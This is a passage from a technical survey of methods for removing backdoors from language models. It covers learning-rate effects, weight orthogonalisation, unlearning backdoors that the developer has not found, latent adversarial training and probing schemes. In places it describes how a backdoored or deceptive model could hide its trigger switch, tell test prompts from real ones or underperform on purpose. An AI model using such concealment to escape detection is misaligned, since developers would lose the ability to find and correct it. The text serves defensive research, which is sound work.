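In the replication, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the behaviour in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, stopping it took more than ten times as many. If only the total amount of training mattered, a third of the learning rate would need about three times as many steps.

A follow-up study looked at this effect in other settings, mostly with Qwen3-235B. In one setting, every prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers that mentioned elephants. The model already behaved as desired on these prompts before training, much like a backdoored model on prompts without the trigger. The researchers then checked whether the trained model also mentioned elephants when the flag was 1, which would mean that the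 training had overridden the condition.

Training often overrode the condition at high learning rates but not at low ones, even with far more steps. When a high rate worked in S steps, a rate N times lower (with N between 6 and 30) was still not enough after 6NS steps, and in some settings after 50NS. For example, if 100 steps were enough at the high rate, a rate ten times lower could still fail after 6,000 steps. These multiples are rough because results varied between runs that differed only in the order of the training data.

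High learning rates often reduced the models' abilities as well. In the elephant setting, 40 examples of olympiad problems restored most of the lost mathematical ability without bringing back much of the conditional behaviour. The researchers think the high rate had suppressed the ability instead of destroying it. The conditional behaviour could also have been suppressed instead of destroyed, but they measured only outputs and did not try to retrain it.

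A claim that a backdoor resists training is poorly supported if the researchers tried only standard learning rates. The follow-up study recommends also trying rates about ten times higher.

The opposite problem is a test backdoor that almost any training would remove. A new method may succeed on such a backdoor only because the backdoor is weak. Another 2026 study measured this fragility for 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. The behaviours included insulting the user, mentioning cats, replying in Spanish and bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The study tracked how far the behaviour's rate fell before the model's mathematics score did. The baseline is to send a random share of prompts to a broken model that outputs only gibberish. This would lower both numbers together, so a treatment achieves something only if the behaviour's rate falls faster than the score.

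The behaviour was easiest to remove in test cases where it came from a fixed system prompt, a block of instructions placed before every conversation. Pirate training stopped the behaviour without reducing the model's performance in mathematics, probably by teaching the model to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the researchers added the instructions only at test time, the behaviour mostly survived pirate training. It did not survive when they instead asked the model to talk like a pirate and trained it to answer normally.

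Backdoors trained into the weights lasted longer, especially if that training had updated all the weights instead of an adapter. Pirate training reduced the behaviour of the most robust ones by about 25 percent on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10 percent. The SOAP optimiser, longer training and some other factors that had seemed important in the replication made little difference here. Distillation again made the backdoors weaker.

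Recency alone doesn't seem to explain why later training so easily wipes out what a model has just learned. When the researchers trained a model on the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training, it kept most of what it had memorised. They note, though, that memorised answers may survive more easily than complex behaviours.

This study also measured only outputs, so the backdoors it found most robust are those whose effects on outputs persisted most. Model organisms can even stop misbehaving without any training. One with a gender-related bias did not show it on WildChat, a common collection of real user conversations. A tester who used only those conversations could have credited a treatment with removing the bias, when the conversations would not have revealed it even before the treatment.

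### A condition with many triggers

Most of these backdoors depend on a fixed string. In another study, the condition was that the user is politically conservative, which many different prompts can convey. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 300 multiple-choice political questions from users who described themselves. The model learned to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal users, each with a probability above 99 percent. The target behaviour was the conservative answer, which the system prompt described as a view to keep secret from the model's developer.

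Adversarial training could make a model less inclined to produce the behaviour at all, make it less likely to believe that the condition holds, or teach it to tell the developer's test prompts from real ones. Hubinger and colleagues feared the last of these. The danger grows as training goes on, because each success leaves the developer with fewer prompts to train on that still produce the behaviour.

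Training the model to give liberal answers to 16 clearly conservative users raised the share of liberal answers to other conservative users from almost zero to about 76 percent. A separate run used 16 users who mentioned liking guns but gave no other clear sign of being conservative. Liberal answers to clearly conservative users then rose to 85 percent, and to 99 percent with 800 such examples. So training on a narrow set of prompts that only suggested a conservative user also changed the answers to clearly conservative users, and there was little sign that the model had learned to spot the test prompts.

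After only three steps of the first run, the model treated both groups of users alike, so its answers were nearly independent of c(x). But liberal answers to liberal users also became less common. The run had therefore changed the model's ordinary behaviour, which Kim and colleagues' definition of removal forbids. The researchers note that a real developer would mix in ordinary examples to prevent this, but that doing so might make the model treat the two groups differently again.

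The researchers tested how the model classified users by having it complete a sentence describing the user's political leaning. After training on the gun owners, it described most conservative users as liberal. In the toy model, this would correspond to damaging the detector s(x) instead of lowering w. However, the researchers consider the measure fragile, and it measures only outputs. A model can describe a user as liberal while its activations represent the user as conservative.

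They also tried training only on liberal users, with 2,400 prompts and liberal answers. At a learning rate of 0.00001, conservative answers to conservative users fell from about 100 to 12 percent. Most of the fall seems to have coincided with a spike in the training error. A second model, built the same way with a different random seed, improved by only 58 percentage points. The first model improved by 20 points at a learning rate of 0.000003 and by 5 points at 0.000001. Scores on the MMLU test of general knowledge did not fall at the two higher rates.

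These results are more encouraging than those of 2024, but the researchers did not try to retrain the behaviour, so it may only have been suppressed. The results come from one small model with two possible answers to each question, and Hubinger and colleagues also found backdoors in small models easy to remove, at least with reinforcement learning.

### Editing the weights when the trigger is known

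If the developer knows the trigger, they can edit the weights directly. Kim and colleagues (October 2026) do this with weight orthogonalisation, which involves no gradient-based training. It changes the matrices that add each layer's results to the activations, so that no layer can add anything in the direction associated with the backdoor. Because this direction overlaps with the refusal directions, the edit also has to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

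The method has four steps:

1. The defender runs 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averages the activations at each layer over the tokens of the answers. The difference between the two averages, after removing the part that lies along the ordinary average and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction b.
2. The defender compares 100 answers that refuse harmful requests with 100 that comply. This gives four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix R.
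3. The defender computes u = b − RRᵀb, the part of b at right angles to all four refusal directions, and replaces each output matrix W with

   W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

4. The defender repeats the edit from layer 12 to layer 34, in order. Each edit changes what the later layers receive, so after each one the defender fits a small correction that brings the refusal components back to their original values.

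Because bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying W′ by bᵀ gives bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix adds nothing along b. Since u is at right angles to the refusal directions, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the edit doesn't change what the matrix adds along them.

A two-dimensional example shows how this edit differs from deleting b. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a layer would add (1, 2) to the activations. The backdoor component is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2b leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which changes the refusal component from 1 to −0.32. The edit instead subtracts (0, 2.75), a multiple of u = (0, 0.8), and leaves (1, −0.75). The backdoor component is now zero, and the refusal component is still 1.

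Kim and colleagues tested the method on two 4-billion-parameter models, Gemma-3 and Qwen3. They gave each model six backdoors, one at a time. Each backdoor combined one of two kinds of trigger with one of three behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests or inserting a secret key into code. The table shows the average attack success rate over the six backdoors, in percent.

| Treatment | Gemma | Qwen |
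|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the same examples with the trigger added | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| CROW (fine-tuning that keeps activations consistent between layers) | 5.0 | 63.3 |
| BD-VAX (suppressing suspicious components, then fine-tuning) | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| Weight orthogonalisation | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The averages combine results that differed by type of backdoor. Fine-tuning with the trigger added brought the rate down to 1 percent or less for every insult and refusal backdoor, and did better than weight orthogonalisation on seven of those eight. It failed on the four code backdoors, where the rate stayed between 84 and 92 percent, while weight orthogonalisation reached zero on all of them. The code backdoors need both the trigger and a request for code. The 100 training examples all contained the trigger but were general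 instructions, so most of them probably didn't meet the condition. A developer who knows the trigger can therefore still train on prompts that don't meet the backdoor's other conditions.

The stronger argument for editing is that it changes less of the rest of the model. Removing the refusal backdoors by fine-tuning with the trigger added made the models comply with 12 to 19 percentage points more harmful requests, while weight orthogonalisation added 2 to 9 points. Fine-tuning also shifted the probabilities of tokens in ordinary answers much more. CROW did well on Gemma but reduced its capability by 15 percent. The average effect of weight orthogonalisation on safety is less reliable. On Qwen, harmful answers fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because they fell by 28.5 points for one backdoor. For the other five, they rose by about 1.2 points on average.

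The method was least effective on refusal backdoors, where up to 15.5 percent of triggered prompts still produced the behaviour on Qwen. The target behaviour in these backdoors is itself a refusal, so an edit that protects refusal also protects part of the backdoor.

The fragile-backdoor findings are also relevant to this comparison, because Kim and colleagues installed most of their backdoors with small adapters, which tend to make weaker ones. Ordinary fine-tuning still failed to remove many of these backdoors, but the researchers tried it with only 100 examples and one learning rate, and did not try anything like pirate training. Weight orthogonalisation lowered the rate of the insult from 100 percent to between 0.5 and 5 percent in three further tests, which used a model with 12 billion parameters and two models with backdoors trained into all their weights.

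The main results measure removal by the models' outputs on 200 triggered prompts for each backdoor. If a backdoor never fires in 200 prompts, the 3/n rule bounds its rate at 1.5 percent, but only for a model that always picks the most likely token, as these did. The scoring counted any answer with words such as "sorry" as a refusal, so it would have caught slightly reworded refusals. But the capability tests used prompts without the trigger, so they could not show whether triggered prompts now get answers as good as untriggered ones, which Kim and colleagues' own definition of removal requires.

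They also examined the network's activations. For an insult backdoor in Gemma, the trigger originally moved the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. After the edit, triggered and untriggered prompts had the same position along that direction. This measurement covers only one direction in the activations. The method leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so they can still represent the trigger, and nobody trained a probe to test what the later layers retain. Kim and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the backdoor can be relearned.

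### Whether removing one backdoor weakens others

Weight orthogonalisation cannot remove a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes unknown ones. They used six Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a string of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The behaviours came in pairs: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing in upper or lower case, and stating "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

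To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model for 20 steps on web text. They inserted its trigger into 1 percent of the samples and kept the original text after it, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then measured the attack success rate of all eight backdoors. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so any weakening of the other seven came from the removal rather than general forgetting.

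Removing one backdoor often removed or weakened others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also stopped the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. In every model, removing other kinds of backdoor hardly weakened the two fixed-sentence backdoors, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language.

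To explain the pattern, they compared how much each removal changes the network. For each component, they measured the average distance d between its activations before and after the removal training, on prompts with a given trigger. The difference between removals i and j is then the sum over all components,

CASD(i, j) = Σ |dᵢ − dⱼ|,

which they call the cross activation shift distance. To predict whether removing German also removes French, they used prompts with the French trigger and compared the changes from the German removal with those from removing French directly. The closer the two were, the less of the French backdoor remained. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped quickly.

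The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it pools many steps of the same training runs, and both the distance and the attack success rate fall during a successful run. The measure also leaves out direction, so it gives the same value for two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions.

Bouger and colleagues propose using the effect as a kind of vaccination. A developer would plant backdoors and later remove them, hoping that this also removes any planted by an attacker. The experiments on the Gaperon models come closest to testing this, because those models already had French and German backdoors from their original training. Bouger and colleagues added the others later, and removing the lower-case one weakened both older backdoors.

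However, an attacker's trigger may look nothing like the developer's. Bouger and colleagues point out that the models may partly have learned to ignore any string of three odd words. They tested a different form of trigger only once, replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This pair may not have been a good choice, since other backdoors had shown a stronger link with the French one. More triggered examples and higher learning rates both made removal spread further, so a developer could probably strengthen the effect, but would need to check how doing so changed the rest of the model.

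All of these results concern outputs. The activation measurements compare removals with each other and do not show whether information about a trigger remains. Bouger and colleagues did not try to retrain the backdoors they had stopped.

The method also gives developers no way to confirm that it has removed an unknown backdoor. They can check that their own backdoors are gone, but they need the attacker's trigger to test for the attacker's. Calculating the shift distance requires that trigger too, because it compares each removal with a direct removal of the backdoor in question. In addition, the insult in the running example is a fixed reply, and fixed replies were the behaviours that removing other backdoors hardly affected.

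## Provoking the behaviour by changing internal activations

A trigger produces the target behaviour by changing some of the network's activations. An adversary that can change activations itself doesn't need to find the trigger, because it can make the same change while the model processes an ordinary prompt. In the toy model, a prompt without "heron-7" has s(x) = 0 and a score of −8. If the adversary adds 1 to s(x), the score rises to 4 and the model insults the user 98 percent of the time. This works even if the detector responds only to the factors of RSA-2048, because the adversary can set the result of the check without knowing the factors.

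In latent adversarial training, an adversary changes the model's internal ("latent") activations to provoke the behaviour, and training changes the weights so that the model behaves well anyway.

### The Agent and the Surgeon

A proposal posted on an AI alignment forum in 2022 described this as a contest between an Agent, the model in training, and a Surgeon, which alters the Agent's activations, for example by adding 5 to one of them. The Surgeon has full knowledge of what the Agent was about to do. It can choose changes by following the gradient of the Agent's error, or by trying random ones and keeping the most damaging. The author wanted the Surgeon to be a simple program that people could understand, because a Surgeon with goals of its own might train the Agent to serve them.

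An unrestricted Surgeon would always win. For example, if the Agent must never write the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer's activations towards that word, whatever the earlier layers have computed. The author therefore suggested denying the Surgeon access to the last few layers and allowing it to make only small changes to a small share of the activations in any layer (perhaps 10 percent). Developers will notice if these limits are too loose, because the Surgeon will still win every time. The author expected them to find suitable limits by experimenting on small models.

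The method also needs a switch that the Surgeon can reach. The author guessed that a model just beginning to deceive its developers would have a part that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. Flipping the switch during training would bring out the bad behaviour so that training could correct it. But the author thought the method would fail once a model had become robustly deceptive, because the model might by then have obscured the relevant computation. Developers would therefore have to use the method from the start of training, so it would not help a company that has downloaded a backdoored model.

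One reader asked whether training against a Surgeon would itself favour networks with more obscure internals. It could, because training keeps any change to the weights that lowers the error, and making the switch harder to reach lowers the error just as removing the switch does. Another reader replied that a network could bring this about only if it could observe and control its own activations. That answers the worry about deliberate concealment, but training could make the switch harder to reach without the network intending it.

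### One training step

Suppose a developer cuts the network at one layer into an early segment f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a late segment g, which turns those activations into an answer. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations between them. With θ for the weights, y for the desired answer and L for the error, the training objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

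For each prompt, the adversary looks for the perturbation of length at most ε that causes the largest error. The developer looks for the weights that minimise the sum of these largest errors.

In an example from the toy model, the prompt is untagged, the desired answer is polite, w = 12 and ε = 1, and the adversary can change only s. The error grows with s, so the adversary raises s from 0 to 1, and the model insults the user 98 percent of the time. Training then lowers w by the learning rate times the insult rate times the perturbed value of s. With a learning rate of 1, this step is 0.98 × 1, and w falls from 12 to about 11. After ten rounds, w is about 6.3 and the insult rate under perturbation is 16 percent. Ordinary training on the same prompt would leave w at 12.

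In a language model, the adversary has to search thousands of activations at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, the adversary perturbs the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a limit of 6.0 on the length of the perturbation. It improves the perturbation with 16 steps of projected gradient descent, which shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds the limit. The developer then holds the perturbation fixed, makes four updates to a low-rank adapter, and repeats the process.

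Developers usually mix in unperturbed examples of good answers to protect the model's ordinary abilities.

### The experiments of 2024

The adversary in the objective above is untargeted, meaning that it is optimised only to make the desired answer less likely. It may succeed by making the model write nonsense, which reveals little about a backdoor. A targeted adversary is optimised to make a specified bad answer more likely. It is better at exposing a particular behaviour, but the developer has to know roughly what that behaviour is.

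Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They planted eight backdoors in each model and then trained it on clean data while an adversary perturbed either the input or a hidden layer. The adversary used no information about the triggers or the target behaviours. In an image classifier, perturbing a hidden layer gave the best combinations of accuracy on clean images and on images with triggers. The advantage over perturbing the input was large when the trigger was a patch on the image, but very small when it was a natural feature of the scene.

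The results for text generation were mixed. For the same backdoors in Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbing a hidden layer worked better than perturbing the token embeddings with one set of training conversations and worse with another. Some settings of both methods made backdoors stronger. Casper and colleagues also found latent adversarial training less predictable than the input version, sensitive to the choice of layer, and hard to configure because the size of a perturbation has no clear meaning.

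Targeted perturbations did better in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which used five Llama-2 models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The defender did not know the triggers and had only a vague idea of the bad behaviour, from a separate collection of harmful answers. The baseline treatment was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers to the same prompt. The table shows results for four of the models, whose answers were scored for safety by a separate model, with higher scores being safer.

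| Trigger | With trigger, untreated | With trigger, DPO | With trigger, DPO and perturbations | Without trigger, DPO and perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Plain DPO, the same training without the perturbations, left the triggered scores below zero, which is good evidence that the perturbations matter. In the last two columns, however, the trigger still lowered the treated models' scores by between 1.1 and 3.9 points. The unusual string may account for some of this gap, but the models do not clearly meet Kim and colleagues' definition of removal, under which a triggered prompt should get the same answers as an untriggered one. This weakens Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method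 solves the problem posed by the Sleeper Agents experiments. Giving the defender another team's guesses at the triggers raised the triggered scores slightly further.

Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that this training removes the mechanism behind a behaviour. They tested whether retraining could restore dangerous knowledge they had removed, but not whether it could restore the backdoors. Repeated training on two examples recovered about 60 percent of the lost performance, compared with 75 percent when the removal had not used perturbations.

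A third method, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), restricts the adversary to a single perturbation that must work for all prompts. It does so because, in several backdoored models, the trigger moved the activations at layer 9 of 32 in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. The adversary adds the perturbation to the last five tokens at that layer, with no limit on its magnitude. The defender does not know the trigger and represents the bad behaviour by one word, "Sure", at the start of an answer to a harmful request. In seven models with backdoors for harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from at least 82 percent to at most about 9 percent.

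Zeng and colleagues also compared BEEAR, which trains the model against perturbed activations, with training against prompts found by a gradient search. In one test, the trigger was 12 tokens at the start of the prompt, but the search looked for 12-token strings at the end. After 21 hours, the real trigger still worked 79 percent of the time. With BEEAR, it worked 8 percent of the time after about six minutes. The prompt search did about as well as BEEAR only when it used the trigger's actual length and position.

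The eighth model was a copy of the Sleeper Agents code backdoor. It wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the treatment and on none afterwards. This is limited evidence, since 17 clean results only bound the failure rate at about 16 percent, even if the tasks are a random sample. The defender's examples of unsafe code also came from a held-out part of the dataset used to install the backdoor, so the defender knew the target behaviour far better than a real defender would.

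### Later tests

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B with three backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent and a helpfulness score out of 10 for answers to ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | Untreated | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Helpfulness before and after BEEAR |
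|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84 | 58 | 8 | 5.3 → 1.6 |
| Shakespearean style | 93 | 88 | 59 | 5.2 → 4.7 |
| Sentence structure | 78 | 24 | 16 | 5.0 → 4.6 |

BEEAR reduced the backdoors more than fine-tuning did, but it nearly destroyed the model in one case and left the backdoor mostly working in another. Iwahana and colleagues were comparing it with their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. Even so, a developer who didn't know the trigger could not have told the second case from the third, because the helpfulness scores were nearly the same and measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger.

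Their own method plants a dummy backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, much like the vaccination that Bouger and colleagues proposed. It cut the three rates to between 1 and 7 percent without reducing helpfulness. However, the dummy must have the same target behaviour as the unknown backdoor. Training away a dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests.

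Iwahana and colleagues also tested whether different triggers shift the activations in similar directions, which bears on whether they flip a common switch. They compared the average shifts by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different kinds, such as an inserted word and a writing style. The similarity varied more in the early layers. We would expect this pattern if separate detectors fed a shared switch, but triggers that lead to similar answers may produce similar activations for that reason alone. The high similarity also makes BEEAR's failure on the Shakespearean trigger harder to explain, since one perturbation should then be able to stand in for many triggers.

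Researchers still use latent adversarial training, mostly for purposes other than removing backdoors. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses it against jailbreaks. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains a model to disagree with statements that express undesirable traits, while the adversary pushes it to agree.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that an adversary aiming at fixed harmful answers provokes only a narrow range of bad behaviour, while real jailbreaks produce more varied behaviour. Their adversary has no target and searches for perturbations that change the model's behaviour strongly and in different ways. For backdoors, Zeng and colleagues similarly warn that BEEAR may do little if the defender trains against harmful answers but the attacker wants the model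 to insert particular web addresses.

It is also unclear how well these methods would work against the most durable backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the 2026 replication on Llama models, did not include activation attacks. Because ordinary fine-tuning can remove some test backdoors, a success for latent adversarial training is weak evidence for the method without a comparison like the one with plain DPO.

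### How much freedom to give the adversary

All these methods need a limit on the adversary, and the toy model shows why it is hard to set. Add a second activation, u(x), which is 0 on ordinary prompts and rises when a user asks for an insult, say for a line in a play:

z(x) = −8 + w · s(x) + u(x).

The adversary has to add 12 to the score to bring the insult rate to 98 percent. The shortest perturbation of s and u that does this has length 12/√(w² + 1). This length is about 1 for the backdoored model (w = 12), 8.5 for the suppressed one (w = 1), and 12 for a model that never had the backdoor (w = 0).

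With a limit of 12 or more, the adversary can make even the clean model insult the user. Any model that can write a sentence has activations that lead to that sentence, and an adversary with enough freedom can produce them. Training cannot prevent this without also removing the model's ability to write insults on request. So the adversary's success does not show that a model has a backdoor. The adversary could also provoke bad behaviour by disturbing something harmless, such as a part of the network that predicts what a hostile opponent would do.

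Tests with random noise have a similar problem. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a test for deliberate underperformance that adds noise to a model's weights, in the hope of disrupting whatever holds its performance down. Performance sometimes rose, but the test was unreliable and could not distinguish models that were underperforming deliberately from models that only needed better prompting.

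A limit that is too tight lets the backdoor survive. With w = 12 and ε = 0.1, the adversary raises the insult rate to only about 0.1 percent, and the resulting update to w is almost 9,000 times smaller than with ε = 1. A moderate limit can mislead the developer. If the adversary can change s by at most 0.5, and the developer trains until the worst perturbation produces an insult 1 percent of the time, w is still 6.8. The real tag changes s by 1, so it still produces an insult 23 percent of the time.

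A network can also spread its switch over many activations. Suppose the tag raises 100 activations from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 0.12. The tag still adds 12 to the score, but the shortest perturbation with the same effect now has length 7.7 instead of 1. An adversary limited to perturbations of length 1 gets an insult rate of only 0.16 percent, barely above the 0.09 percent it would get from the clean model. Deliberate obfuscation could raise the required length much further, and the switch would be even harder to flip if the adversary could alter only a few activations.

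Surviving the adversary would rule out a backdoor only if the trigger's effect on the activations lay within the limit, at a layer the adversary could perturb, and the model behaved well under every allowed perturbation of the prompts in question. Gradient search doesn't establish that the model behaves well under every perturbation, because it can miss the worst one. The trigger's effect may also be far larger than the limit. In the insult backdoor that Kim and colleagues examined, the trigger moved the activations by about 39 standard deviations along one direction, so a limit based on how much ordinary prompts differ would exclude it. A developer who knows the trigger can measure its effect and set the limit above it, but can also test and train on the trigger directly.

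The network may also learn to recognise the perturbations. Casper and colleagues point out that many perturbed activations are ones that no real prompt would produce. The late segment could learn to answer politely when it receives these activations but still show the conditional behaviour when it receives those that the trigger produces. Hubinger and colleagues raised a similar concern about adversarial training on prompts.

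## Freezing one segment of a network and training another

Perturbing activations does not make clear which part of a network holds a behaviour. To examine the parts separately, a developer can again cut the network into the early segment f and the late segment g, freeze one (hold its weights fixed) and train another network against it. In the toy model, a cut just after the detector puts s(x) in f and the weight w in g.

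| Scheme | Frozen | Trained | What passing is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | f | A probe that guesses c(x) from f(x) | The probe fails, so g receives no usable sign of the condition |
| Censoring | The probe | f | New probes fail too, so training has removed that sign from f |
| Drawing out | g | A new early segment | No early segment can make g produce the behaviour |
| Replacing | The segment the developer keeps | A new segment, on clean data | The behaviour disappeared with the discarded segment |

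Researchers have published methods similar to each of the four schemes, mostly for image classifiers and for fairness in automated decisions. The combination is an illustration rather than an established method.

### Probing the early segment

To probe f, the developer runs it on a set of prompts, half of them with "heron-7" pasted in, and saves the activations. They then train a probe h to estimate the probability p = h(f(x)) that the tag is present, by minimising the log-loss

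−E[ c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p) ],

where E is the average over prompts and c is short for c(x). Finally, they measure the probe's accuracy on new prompts, where guessing would score 50 percent. This is the cheapest of the four schemes, because f runs only once on each prompt and the probe is small. A successful probe is not evidence of a backdoor, because clean models encode the tag too.

The probe has to learn the condition itself, not the behaviour it leads to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model that switches from English to French when it reads three particular Latin words. Probes trained at each layer to tell ordinary French text from English classified triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and later layers. Yet the trigger's signal was present throughout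 the network. Replacing the last token's activations at any single layer with those from a run in which the trigger had been overwritten almost entirely stopped the switch to French.

A defender looking for signs of French would have missed this backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker because they also found that direction to be poorly defined in the layers where the signal was best hidden.

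The labels also have to match the condition the model uses, not just the known trigger. Four of the five other orders of the three Latin words caused the switch at least 96 percent of the time, and the fully reversed order did so 70 percent of the time. A developer who labelled reordered triggers as "untriggered" would train the probe on a condition that the model doesn't use.

### Training the early segment to defeat the probe

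If the probe succeeds, the developer can freeze it and train f to defeat it. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) used this idea to make automated decisions fairer. In one experiment, a network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An adversary, serving as the probe, was trained to predict the person's gender from the network's activations, and the network learned to make those predictions fail.

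Applied to a conditional behaviour, the objective is

min over θ, max over φ of E[ L(g(f(x)), y) ] + λ E[ c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p) ],

where θ stands for the weights of f, φ for those of the probe, y for the desired answer and L for the error on the task. The second term is the log-loss with its sign reversed. The probe raises it by guessing well, and f lowers it by making the probe guess badly. When half the prompts have the tag, the average in this term is close to 0 for a probe that is always right and confident, and −0.69 for one that always answers "50 percent". The number λ sets how much task performance the developer will give up to hide the condition.

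Without the first term, f could succeed by producing the same activations for every prompt. Edwards and Storkey point out this trivial solution and prevent it by also training the network to predict accurately and to keep enough information to reconstruct the input.

Finding the best possible probe after every small change to f would take too long, so Edwards and Storkey alternate between updating the network and updating the adversary. The network's training signal is weak if the adversary is too good and uninformative if it is too poor. They also tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above about 90 percent and the network's when that accuracy fell below about 60 percent, which sometimes improved the results.

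A developer who wants to verify removal can work in longer rounds and finish with a separate check:

```
repeat:
    freeze f and g
    train a new probe h to predict c(x) from f(x)
    measure the accuracy of h on new prompts
    if the accuracy is close to 50%, leave the loop
    freeze h
    train f (and g if necessary) to answer well and make h fail

final check:
    freeze f and g
    train several new probes, some of them stronger than h
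    report the highest accuracy on new prompts
```

A small example shows why the final check matters. Suppose each activation varies independently from prompt to prompt, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The tag raises one activation by 4, another by 2, another by 1, and each of 100 others by 0.2. The probe selects one activation and classifies a prompt as tagged when that activation is above the midpoint between its averages for tagged and untagged prompts. Its accuracy is Φ(d/2), where d is the effect of the tag on that activation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In each round, the developer trains f until the tag no longer affects the activation that the probe reads.

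| Round | Effect of the tag (d) | Accuracy of the new probe | Accuracy of the same probe after training f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 54% | (the developer stops) |

A stronger probe can be right 84 percent of the time even though the weaker probe's accuracy of 54 percent looks close to chance. The stronger probe adds up the 100 remaining activations. The tag raises their sum by 20, and the standard deviation of the sum is 10, so d is 2, which corresponds to 84 percent accuracy.

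The final check also needs new probes, because the objective rewards any change that makes the frozen probe wrong, and removing the information is only one such change. In round 1, f could instead learn to lower the first activation by 4 on tagged prompts. The frozen probe, with its threshold at 2, would then classify nearly every prompt as untagged and be right 49 percent of the time, but a new probe with its threshold at −2 would be right 98 percent of the time.

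Edwards and Storkey say it is unrealistic to expect the adversary to reach its optimum during training. In their fairness experiments, they measured the accuracy of the network's decisions and the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. On both census and hospital data, their method achieved a better trade-off than an earlier method over most of the range they tried. Giving the adversary more weight narrowed the gap, but only up to a point. These results concern outputs, so they do not show how much a new adversary could still have read from the activations.

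Censoring takes much more compute than probing because each round trains f again. Like probing, it needs prompts that meet the condition. If it succeeded completely, the model would be unable to quote the tag back to a user.

### Drawing the behaviour out of the late segment

Freezing g allows a test that needs no trigger. The developer replaces f with a new early segment f′ and trains it to make g produce the target behaviour on ordinary prompts:

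```
freeze g
give a new early segment f′ random weights
train f′ on ordinary prompts so that g(f′(x)) is an insult
measure how often g(f′(x)) is an insult on new prompts
```

If no early segment could make g insult the user, then no trigger could either, because a trigger can affect g only through the activations that reach it. In practice, the developer learns only that this training run failed to find such a segment. The method takes as much compute as training a new early segment, which may be a large part of the model.

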